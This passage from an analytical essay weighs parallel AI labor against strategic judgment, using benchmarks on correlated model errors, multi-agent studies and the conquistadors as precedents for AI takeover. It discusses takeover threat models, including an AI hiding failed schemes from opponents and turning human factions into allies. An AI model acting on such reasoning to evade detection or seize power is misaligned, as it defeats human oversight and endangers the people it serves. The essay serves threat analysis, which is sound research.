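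That calculation assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose the AI system tries its schemes one after another, and each failure has a 20 percent chance of alerting opponents, who then block the rest. Its chance of ever succeeding is

0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.8),

or about 9 percent. The objection is fair as logic, since a general tendency for ability to pay less over long horizons can't rule out a single exception. It becomes a strong reason to expect AI to win only if the system can hide its failures or recognize the right scheme without trying the others.

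A fourth reply disputes that people with AI tools can keep up. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since programs improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. The same could happen in strategy, where humans would end up approving plans they could no longer improve. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden events, so it is a poor guide to how soon this might happen, but it shows that the partnership can be temporary. Also, if one state keeps the best system secret, its rivals will have only weaker AI tools to help them compete against it.

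### When every side has the same labor

The partnership also matters because, if people on all sides have AI tools, much of the advantage from labor disappears. Suppose a side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, which is its effective labor multiplied by the quality of its judgment. The table compares the ambitious state with one rival, using λ = 0.5 as in the AI Futures Model.

| Copies, state and rival | Whose judgment is better | State's chance of winning |
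|---|---|---|
| 10 million and 1 million | Equal | 76% |
| 10 million and 1 million | Rival's is twice as good | 61% |
| 10 million each | Equal | 50% |
| 10 million each | Rival's is twice as good | 33% |
| 10 billion each | Rival's is twice as good | 33% |

While the state has ten times as many copies as its rival, it can have worse judgment and still be the favorite. Once the rival catches up in copies, the side with better judgment is the favorite, and a thousandfold increase in both sides' copies doesn't change that. Each side still needs its copies, because it would lose if it stopped using them, but labor no longer gives either side an advantage.

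Gans cites a related argument about AI in business from the economist Agrawal and colleagues, who say that as AI makes prediction cheaper, the human judgment that goes with it becomes more valuable. Ten million copies could estimate how each neighbor would respond to each offer, but the cabinet would still have to decide which risks to take.

The table assumes that one side can have better judgment than the other, but that advantage may also cancel out. If both cabinets rent the same model and ask it similar questions, they get similar advice. The remaining differences are then geography, wealth, existing alliances and luck. Equal labor makes judgment matter more only if one side still has better judgment, either because it has a better model or because its leaders use the same model better. Labor may also remain unequal, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as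 many copies of the same model.

### Tests of AI as a strategist

The quality of AI's own judgment depends partly on the strategic task being tested. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*'s special issue "Can AI Do Strategy?", ranks these tasks by how hard they are for language models.

| Difficulty for a language model | Strategic work |
|---|---|
| Easy | Gathering information, combining the views of many stakeholders, applying a standard framework to a company |
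| Somewhat harder | Drawing analogies, recombining familiar ideas, routine calculation |
| Hard | Finding the best explanation for a puzzling event, deduction in unfamiliar cases, tracing cause and effect, devising new strategies |
| Out of reach, according to the paper | Scientific and strategic breakthroughs |

A model will readily propose a loyalty program or a longer warranty for a company that sells mid-priced home fitness equipment and wants to keep its customers. The paper explains the ranking by the fact that models favor patterns that appear often in their training text, so they do well on those and badly on rare ones.

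Some of the numbers come from tests of explanation. In one, a model reads a description of an event and has to give a plausible explanation of its cause. Models from 2020 scored about 45 percent, models from 2025 about 72 percent and people 96 percent. On more than a dozen later benchmarks of this skill, the best models were on average 20 to 30 percent behind people. The paper also relies on experiments from 2023 in which models could decode text with every letter shifted by 13 places, a common puzzle, but failed when the shift was 2. They recalled the birthdays of famous people 99 percent of the time and those of obscure people about 23 percent of the time.

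These results are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. On the first benchmark, models closed more than half of the gap with people in five years. AI's 2026 results in mathematics have also made outdated the claim that the design of language models puts scientific breakthroughs out of reach. Strategic breakthroughs may still differ from scientific ones, though. A machine can check a proof, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on who else has it. The paper quotes a standard definition of competitive advantage, from the management scholar Jay Barney, as a strategy that creates value and that no competitor is using at the same time. A model that leans toward common ideas has trouble meeting that definition because it may give the same good idea to every competitor who asks.

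None of these benchmarks has an opponent, and their questions are mostly separate from one another. A closer test would put planners through whole campaigns in which rivals respond and early choices limit later ones. Such a test could show large differences quickly. With the probabilities used earlier, the planner who is right 90 percent of the time would win about 12 of 20 simulated campaigns, and the one who is right 70 percent of the time would win about 3. Detecting an edge as small as 52 to 48 would take nearly 5,000 campaigns. But the simulation's designers have to decide how rivals respond, so a planner could do well by learning the designers' assumptions. Forecasting contests avoid this problem because real events settle the answers, but they test only one part of strategy, because forecasters don't have to act on their forecasts or face the consequences.

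Training AI for strategy has a similar difficulty. Barak and Edelman point out that when a reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, the system may learn nothing from most attempts. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which a state can't do with an alliance. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that long tasks are less of an obstacle than this argument implied in 2022. That growth may not carry over to strategy, though, because an AI company can run software tasks thousands of times.

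A strategist also has to get people to follow the plan. Gans opens with a *Star Trek* episode in which Data, an android, takes command of a starship and doesn't explain his orders. A subordinate challenges him and doesn't see that the plan was sound until it has worked. In Gans's model, an AI strategist needs formal authority most when a decision calls for judgment and people doubt the AI's, and least when data are plentiful, because people then come to agree with its analysis anyway. Gans assumes, without testing it, that AI is stronger where data are plentiful. The ambitious state's copies would probably carry out whatever plan the AI strategist chose, but the neighbor whose army the state needs would have to be convinced before the outcome was known.

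## Whether many copies can be turned into better judgment

A planner who gets each linked decision right 90 percent of the time wins far more often than one who manages 70 percent. The ambitious state may have only the weaker planner, but it has ten million copies of it. If nine copies voted on each decision and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90 percent of the time. The state could then match the better planner's judgment with only nine of its copies, which would seriously weaken the strategic-insight view.

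Besides pooling opinions, the state could have its copies write many plans and pick the best, or it could divide one plan among specialists.

### Averaging many opinions

Suppose the cabinet asks its copies how likely the northern neighbor is to accept an alliance, and a single copy's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. Some of that error is peculiar to the copy, which happened to give one report too much weight. The rest is common to all the copies, because the model picked up a mistaken idea of the neighbor in training. Averaging cancels the peculiar errors and leaves the common one. If σ² is the variance of one copy's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the average of n judgments has an error variance of

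σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. At ρ = 0.6, the average of ten copies is typically off by 16 points, and the average of a million by 15.5. The average of ten independent advisers, each as accurate as a single copy, would typically be off by 6.3.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent advisers the group is equivalent to, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

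| Correlation between errors | Ten copies are worth | A thousand | A million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, a million copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent advisers. Halving the correlation would double this limit, but adding more copies would not raise it.

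Votes can do somewhat better than this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough majority still finds the truth if shared influences never push the voters below an even chance of being right. Enlarging the committee never helps on questions that most of its members get wrong together. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) adds that when a question has many possible answers, the wrong votes may be split among them, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Neither exception helps much if the copies have all misread the neighbor in the same way.

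### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have mostly measured shared errors between different models, which ought to disagree more than copies of one model do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case that better models make better committees, although part of the effect may come from faulty answer keys, since good models will agree with each other and be marked wrong wherever the key is mistaken.

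*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nearly what the state hopes to do, which is to combine many judgments into a better one. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each was right about two-thirds of the time. Kohli estimated that a majority vote would be right about 94 percent of the time if the models' errors were independent. The actual vote was right 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

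Forecasting is closer to strategy. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to put probabilities on 568 real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's errors.

That comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models' judgment is. An error here is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so if three forecasters all give heads a 50 percent chance on every toss of a fair coin, their errors correlate perfectly though none is biased. Averaging can't remove that kind of error either, because it comes from the event rather than the forecaster. But much of the models' error was avoidable. The human crowd's average squared error on the same questions was about half that of the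 best model, although the models had only each question and its background.

The three models in Spiro's test are now old, but newer results on a related task are no more encouraging. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of three models that gave trading signals. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

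It is even harder to get copies of one model to make different mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, in competition mathematics, the same model repeats its systematic mistakes from one attempt to the next. Telling some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards did not solve the problem.

Nor does letting them argue. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran teams of up to 30 agents and let the correlation shrink with team size N as

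ρ = cN^(−β).

If β is zero, a team of any size is worth at most 1/c distinct answers. For teams that debated, β was close to zero and the ceiling was between 1.2 and 1.8. On open-ended arithmetic problems, 30 agents that did not see one another's answers produced about six distinct answers, but most of the added variety was different wrong answers. Only mixing model types raised the ceiling. Most of these models were small and anyone can download them, so the exact figures may not hold for the best systems. Still, the results fit Trammell's suspicion that copies with the same biases add little.

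The state's one better option is to give its copies different things to read. If one copy studies the neighbor's trade figures and another studies the memoirs of the neighbor's generals, they will at least not overrate the same document. *Cognitive Cells* includes differing memories among the changes that should lower ρ. But the copies would still interpret what they read in the same way.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models to choose how many must agree when a false yes and a false no aren't equally harmful. The cabinet could require near-unanimity before making an offer it can't withdraw, which would make it more careful but wouldn't improve its judgment.

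### Picking the best of many plans

Voting throws away good answers that only a few copies found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so someone who could recognize right answers would have got nearly all of them.

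Choosing among whole plans also works when decisions are coupled. If each of the cabinet's five decisions has ten options, there are 100,000 complete plans, and the state can assign 100 copies to each. Every copy considers all five decisions together, so the process avoids the risk that separate specialists will miss how the decisions interact. The cabinet can therefore divide the work by plan even though coupling stops it from dividing the work by decision. This is a serious problem for the strategic-insight view, because its defenders can no longer rely on coupling alone and have to argue that the copies cannot tell which plan is good.

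A check that rarely approves a bad plan can still approve more bad plans than good ones. Suppose one plan in a thousand would work, and a check approves every plan that would work but also wrongly approves 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 plans, it approves 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 9 percent of approved plans work. Writing a million plans instead multiplies both numbers by ten, so the share that works stays the same. If the check wrongly approves only one bad plan in a million, 99.9 percent of approved plans work.

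### What mathematics had that strategy lacks

Mathematics has a check of that quality in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an AI system had proved that the smooth flow of a fluid can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot (2026), a team of 10,000 agents took 88 hours. Figures quoted by Willison (2026) show that the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), and that the Lean proof took another 17 hours. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, that much text would cost about $6.5 million.

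A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given the model. Almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000, which is too little to pay for a team of 10,000 agents. It also reports that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs and that three were withdrawn in the first few days.

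The October results are the cleaner evidence for parallel labor, specifically for spreading it across many problems. The model failed on nine problems out of ten, but the failures had little consequence, and a failed attempt at one problem did not harm work on the others. The problems were not entirely separate, though, since Leech and colleagues point out that a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. Within each problem, one capable agent thought for a long time. Other successes combined parallel agents with long effort on a single problem. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

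The Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence that thousands of agents can cooperate on one hard problem, but measuring how much the number of agents contributed would require giving the same problem to a single agent. OpenAI also had a hint about where to look, because it started after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. By then, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related questions for almost a year, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. OpenAI says it did not see their work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

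Copies can fully check a proof by reading it, but they can't fully check a plan for an alliance that way, because its success depends on how the neighboring country's prime minister responds to the offer. They can still check whether the budget adds up, whether the railways can carry the troops, and whether a promise to one ally contradicts a promise to another. Copies can eliminate many bad plans with these checks, but they can't use them to rank the plans that are left.

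If copies grade one another's plans instead, they approve the mistakes they share. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### How far simulation helps

The obvious substitute for a checker is a simulation in which other copies play the rival governments. Suppose the simulation scores each plan, and its errors are as large as the real differences in quality between plans. If errors and quality both follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring plan out of 1,000 will on average be 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the highest-scoring plan out of a million will be 3.4 better. With a perfect simulation, 1,000 plans would be enough to reach 3.2. Removing the simulation's errors would therefore improve the chosen plan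 nearly as much as writing a thousand times as many plans. With the imperfect simulation, the winning plan will on average be only half as far above average as its score suggests, because picking the highest score favors plans that the simulation overrates.

That calculation favors simulation because it assumes that errors are independent across plans. If the model overestimates how trusting the neighbor is, it will overrate every plan that relies on trust, and a larger search will only find more of those plans. If the model assumes that the neighbor accepts such offers 70 percent of the time and the true rate is 40 percent, a million simulated negotiations will yield 70 percent, with a sampling error of about 0.05 percentage points.

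Simulation is more useful when the copies vary the assumptions. Suppose one plan succeeds 90 percent of the time if the neighbor is trusting and 10 percent if it is suspicious, while another succeeds 60 percent of the time either way. A cabinet that has no idea whether the neighbor is trusting, and so treats both cases as equally likely, should choose the second plan, which succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Many copies can search for plans that work in either case, and a state that finds one needs less insight into its neighbor. This seems to be the best reply available to defenders of the parallel-labor view, but someone must still think of the right assumptions to vary, and a plan that works across them may not exist.

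### Dividing one plan among specialists

Governments usually split a plan between ministries. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this works for AI agents by comparing single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using models from three companies. The teams were of four kinds, with or without a coordinator and with or without conversation between members. The table gives the average success rate of one agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

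| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +1.7% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2.1% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are sequences of moves. A single agent makes a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and building the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and spent its effort on messages.

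A coordinator who checks the work limits how much errors grow. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with central checking. These figures come from traces of the agents' work and estimate the extra effort that coordination failures caused, not how often the teams failed. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

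The experiment differs in several ways from the situation of a state with ten million copies. It kept the total number of reasoning rounds the same for teams and single agents, so each team member had fewer rounds to think. A state that adds computers along with copies wouldn't have to cut each copy's rounds. The experiment also involved no negotiation with an opponent, its planning tasks took only a handful of moves, and its teams had at most four members. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

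*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams, of 2 to 100 agents, in 1,620 experiments. Each agent held one piece of the data, and the team had to work out how to combine the pieces. On simple aggregation tasks, such as finding one of the largest numbers, teams of 100 agents still succeeded more than 40 percent of the time. When every agent's answer could depend on every other agent's data, as in sorting one long list, teams of 50 or more agents never succeeded. The agents often shared enough information but failed to put it together. They were open models from 2025 with no procedure to follow, whereas an ordinary program sorts a list easily. A state could supply better procedures for routine work, but it has no comparable program for judging the merits of an alliance.

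More recent work concentrates on making teams cheaper and faster. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, explain why parallel agents often take longer than a single one. A team takes as long as its slowest member, plus the time members spend rediscovering what the planner already knew and the time needed to reconcile their results. One agent can do four ten-minute jobs in 40 minutes, but four agents working in parallel need 42 if rediscovery takes 12 minutes and reconciliation takes 20. Lin, Ye and colleagues start each worker as a copy of the planner's session, so that it knows what the planner knows, and give all the workers a shared set of conventions. On nine tasks, this was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, a commercial coding agent.

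No human ministry can brief its staff that way, which gives AI organizations an advantage in carrying out a plan. But the same method is a drawback when they have to judge a plan, because workers who start from the planner's session also inherit its misreading of the neighbor, which probably makes their errors more alike. The state may therefore need closely matched copies to carry out a plan and deliberately different ones to advise on it.

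Nobody has found a best size for such teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Text use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use rose with every agent added. The experiment tested how much text the agents used, so a team of 32 may still have built something better. The Navier–Stokes project used 10,000 agents, which is a reason not to infer a general limit from experiments with weaker models, at least for work that a machine can check.

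### What the cabinet could hand over

The cabinet could therefore give its copies nearly all the preparation before it writes to the northern neighbor. They could read everything the neighbor has published, list the possible offers, discard those the treasury or the railways can't support, and look for plans that would work under several different assumptions about the neighbor. Each job either splits into independent pieces or produces something another copy can check, and a cabinet that skipped this work would often make worse choices.

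The copies can't yet replace judgment about which assumption is true, or about when the evidence is good enough to make an offer that can't be taken back. Going from ten opinions to a million adds almost nothing on those questions, and the answers can't be checked until the neighbor replies. If the model judges them badly, the state needs a better model or a better-informed person.

Parallel labor might help produce that better model. Copies could make thousands of small forecasts about the neighbor, such as how its parliament will vote next week or whether it will raise a tariff, and the state could check them within a month. It takes several hundred such forecasts to distinguish an adviser who is right 75 percent of the time from one who is right 70 percent of the time, and a large population of copies could make that many quickly. The state could then use the best adviser everywhere. But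 a good record on parliamentary votes is only indirect evidence that an adviser can predict whether the neighbor will keep its word in a war, and there may be only one chance to test that.

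## Small expeditions that conquered large states

Past conquests are a harder test than any simulation, because real opponents responded and most of the losers never got a second attempt. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them to argue against the view that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. In the early 1500s, Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each defeated far larger powers with roughly a thousand of his own countrymen or fewer.

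It is easy to explain a famous victory afterwards as the work of a genius, or as something that was bound to happen. Four questions make both kinds of story harder to tell:

- What numbers and resources did each side have, including its allies?
- Which decisions, if reversed, would plausibly have changed the result?
- Could different people have made those decisions separately?
- How many similar attempts failed?

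If the winner had the larger army at the decisive battle, numbers may explain the result. If reversing one choice would have undone the result, that choice helped settle the outcome, though it may still have been an easy choice. Judging whether it would have is always partly guesswork, since nobody can rerun a war. Asking whether several people could have divided the decisions among themselves tests whether those decisions depended on one another. Counting the expeditions that failed guards against mistaking luck for skill.

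### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The force was ordinary for its time. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) reports that most Spanish expeditions had 250 to 500 men, rarely with more than 20 on horseback. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of perhaps 200,000 people that ruled several million more.

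In September Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Aztecs, and then allied with it. According to a timeline from the University of Idaho, he entered the capital on November 8 and arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, six days later. In May 1520 he had to leave for the coast because the governor of Cuba, whose authority he had defied, had sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles, as the World History Encyclopedia recounts, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled around the end of June with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala.

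The final siege ran from late May to August 13, 1521. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The ranges are wide because, as HistoryNet warns, the conquistadors exaggerated both their deeds and the obstacles they faced. Taken at face value, these figures give the attackers between a quarter and two and a half times the defenders' numbers. The siege that decided the war was therefore a fight between two large armies, and Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the attacking army.

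Supporters of the parallel-labor view can therefore claim Mexico as a victory for numbers. Opponents can reply that Cortés started with 500 men and that recruiting the rest was the strategic achievement. But he didn't do that alone. In the summer of 1520, Tlaxcala's leaders took in the beaten Spaniards when they could have finished them off. Of all the decisions in the conquest, reversing that one would most plausibly have saved the Aztecs.

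Cortés could not be on the coast and in the capital at once, and the massacre his deputy Alvarado carried out in the capital nearly destroyed what Cortés had gained in both places. This is good evidence that linked decisions are hard to divide among people with different judgment. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI strategist could have left a copy of itself in the capital, and the copy would have known the plan and probably weighed the risks in the same way.

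Other work in the campaign was easy to divide among many people. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vinci Non Possum* (1940) describes how workers built 13 small warships in Tlaxcalan territory and porters carried them in pieces over 60 miles of mountain trails to the lake around the capital. The work could be shared this way only because the alliance had supplied the workers and porters and a safe place to build.

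Timing may also have mattered. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, Hassig (2016) asks whether the conquest could as easily have happened in other years, and considers hurricanes, the war season and supplies. If the date made a large difference, some of the success that looks like the result of good judgment came from arriving in the right year.

### Pizarro in Peru

Local allies explain much less of Pizarro's success at Cajamarca in November 1532. He had 168 men and few allies when he seized the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, who had tens of thousands of troops. Atahualpa had let the Spaniards approach because Pizarro promised he came in peace. The Spaniards ambushed his retinue and captured him alive, and the rest of his army held back, perhaps for fear of getting him killed.

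If Atahualpa had stayed with his army and sent an official, Pizarro's expedition would probably have ended at Cajamarca. That makes Cajamarca the best case for the idea that a few decisions can outweigh a huge advantage in numbers. But Pizarro also arrived at an exceptionally good time. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother in the civil war that followed.

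The Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an afternoon's ambush in 1532, but controlling his empire took much longer and many more people. They killed him, allied with other Inca factions and governed through puppet emperors. One of these emperors, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for about a year. The Spaniards again depended on local fighters. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions thousands of warriors from one people, the Cañari, who accompanied a single Spanish commander. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

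### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to take the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo, who based his account on encyclopedia articles, points out that neither an epidemic nor a civil war helped Albuquerque, and that in several battles the enemy had more cannons and gunpowder.

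Albuquerque also wanted much less than the other two. He needed to hold harbors, and he had more support from home. He also had a large advantage at sea. Almost no locally built ship could beat a Portuguese warship, so he could choose where to fight and sail away if the fight went badly. He lost Goa within months of first taking it and recaptured it the same year. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513 is too generous, because his assault on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed outright that year.

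Neither setback ended the campaign. Cortés survived one disaster because an ally took him in, while Albuquerque could survive several because he had ships. A commander who can try again needs less insight into any one battle. Albuquerque's work was also easier to divide, because another captain could have led the attack on any single port. Someone had to consider the ports together to decide which ones would control the trade, but the trade routes probably made much of the answer obvious.

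### Technology, skill and experience

Kokotajlo accepts that the Europeans won partly through better technology, but he argues that technology wasn't enough. He asks the reader to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He concludes that the conquistadors also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. They knew how to win allies, when they could get away with breaking a promise, and how to talk their way out of situations where fighting would have failed.

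He attributes this to experience that the commanders had and their opponents lacked. The Portuguese had spent a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts, and Pizarro had presumably learned from Cortés. He doesn't attribute it to genius, because it would be strange for one small corner of Europe to produce so many exceptional commanders at once.

The thought experiment doesn't isolate skill as well as it seems to. Five hundred warriors from any Mexican city would have been involved in that city's old quarrels, while Cortés was an outsider who claimed to speak for a powerful king overseas. Kokotajlo himself suggests that this claim may have been crucial in getting the Spaniards an audience. Local warriors with the same equipment might have failed because they lacked a neutral leader, even if their leader was as skilled as Cortés.

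Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought he had underrated the Spaniards' equipment. One quoted a military historian who holds that any one of steel, horses or disciplined formations would have given almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. Historians partly support him. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, writes that the advantage in weapons shrank once their novelty wore off, and Kicza thinks firearms had little effect on armies as large as those the Spaniards faced. But Kicza also says that metal weapons gave the Spaniards an excellent advantage at close quarters, so their technological edge was probably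 larger than Kokotajlo allows.

In his talk, Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror has to persuade people to obey, and that each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He puts native allies at 98 percent of Cortés's army. People also join the side they expect others to join, which matters even more among the officers in a coup. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

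If he is right, Karnofsky's claim that each side's total numbers and resources decide the outcome needs a qualification. The starting totals can be a poor guide, because a newcomer may take over much of the other side's strength. The ambitious state would then gain more from dividing its five neighbors against each other than from another million copies. But the larger coalition still wins in this model, and the model works only where enough people already want the ruling power to fall.

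### How much did disease matter?

The most persistent objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that the conquests were mostly due to epidemics. Hennessy calls disease the key factor and gives estimates of the collapse that followed.

| Region | Before the conquest | Late sixteenth century |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 25 million | 1.9 million (1580) |
| Peru | 10 million | 1.5 million (1590) |

One critic argued that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so it stops functioning as a state instead of becoming a smaller one. On this view, the conquests show the danger of pandemics but reveal little about strategy.

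Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Moctezuma was dead and the Spaniards had fled, and that it killed the Spaniards' allies too. He added that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that an empire ten thousand times the size of an invading force would still be a thousand times its size after losing 90 percent of its people.

The reply about timing is strong for 1519, when Cortés won allies and took his hostage without any epidemic. It is weaker for the siege of 1521, which came after smallpox had swept the region. The argument about size is the least convincing because it assumes that a state's strength falls in proportion to its population. In Peru, some of the epidemic's worst damage came from the deaths of two people, the emperor and his heir. Hennessy's figures can't settle the matter because they cover about six decades, mostly after the conquests.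 They are more useful for explaining how Spain kept Mexico and Peru than how it won them. Kokotajlo acknowledges that disease may have helped the Spaniards turn on their own allies later.

For a time he added the caveat that small forces can do this in periods of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading more history, including William Prescott's nineteenth-century narrative. Prescott is an awkward authority because, as Dyck explains, recent historians are trying to move away from his picture of a few brave and resourceful Europeans as the main actors. They don't return to disease as the main cause, though. R. Alan Covey's history of the Inca conquest plays down both disease and technology and gives more weight to Andean soldiers and noblewomen. The caveat about chaos and disruption was sensible, and two of the three cases support it.

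### Whose strategy was it?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall questions the premise that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. He argues that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of Cortés and his 500 men a "blatant falsehood" because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators.

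In a 2021 afterword that Dyck describes, Restall goes further and regrets his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances and brought the Spaniards into them. Kokotajlo had wondered why no ambitious local ruler played the conquistadors off against one another. On Restall's account, Tlaxcala's leaders did something close to this when they used a band of well-armed foreigners to destroy an old enemy. They succeeded in 1521 but misjudged the foreigners, who then broke the treaties and took control of the whole region.

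Strategy still mattered, but several parties were making shrewd decisions at once, so it is a mistake to credit the outcome to one mind. The Spaniards' final advantage also came partly from events nobody planned, such as the arrival of more settlers and further epidemics.

### An insight that many captains shared

The seizures of Moctezuma and Atahualpa, which look like the boldest ideas in the two American conquests, were routine. Kicza writes that from the Canary Islands through the Caribbean to the mainland, the standard Spanish approach was to capture the local leader and rule through him. The chroniclers treated both seizures as an accepted step and showed little sense that they were new. Cortés's break with his governor also followed a pattern. Expeditions that found a rich country normally renounced their sponsor, founded a town to give the break a legal form, and appealed to the king.

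Restall uses this kind of evidence against the idea that a few exceptional men were responsible for the conquests. The method had developed over generations of raiding and settlement, but a new expedition could acquire it by recruiting people who had seen it work. About half of the men at Cajamarca were veterans of the Indies, according to Hennessy, and only one was a professional soldier.

An insight can therefore decide an outcome even if many people at the time would have had it. Capturing Atahualpa probably decided the first stage of the war in Peru, but by 1532 many captains would have thought of it. They were short of money and men rather than insight. Kicza describes leaders who sailed already deep in debt and who struggled to find recruits, because colonists with land or a trade preferred to stay at home.

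This weakens the part of the strategic-insight view that relies on rare ability. Any AI model trained on history books can draw on accounts of how Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire. The developer may not need an AI strategist as gifted as Bismarck if a competent planner can look up what worked before.

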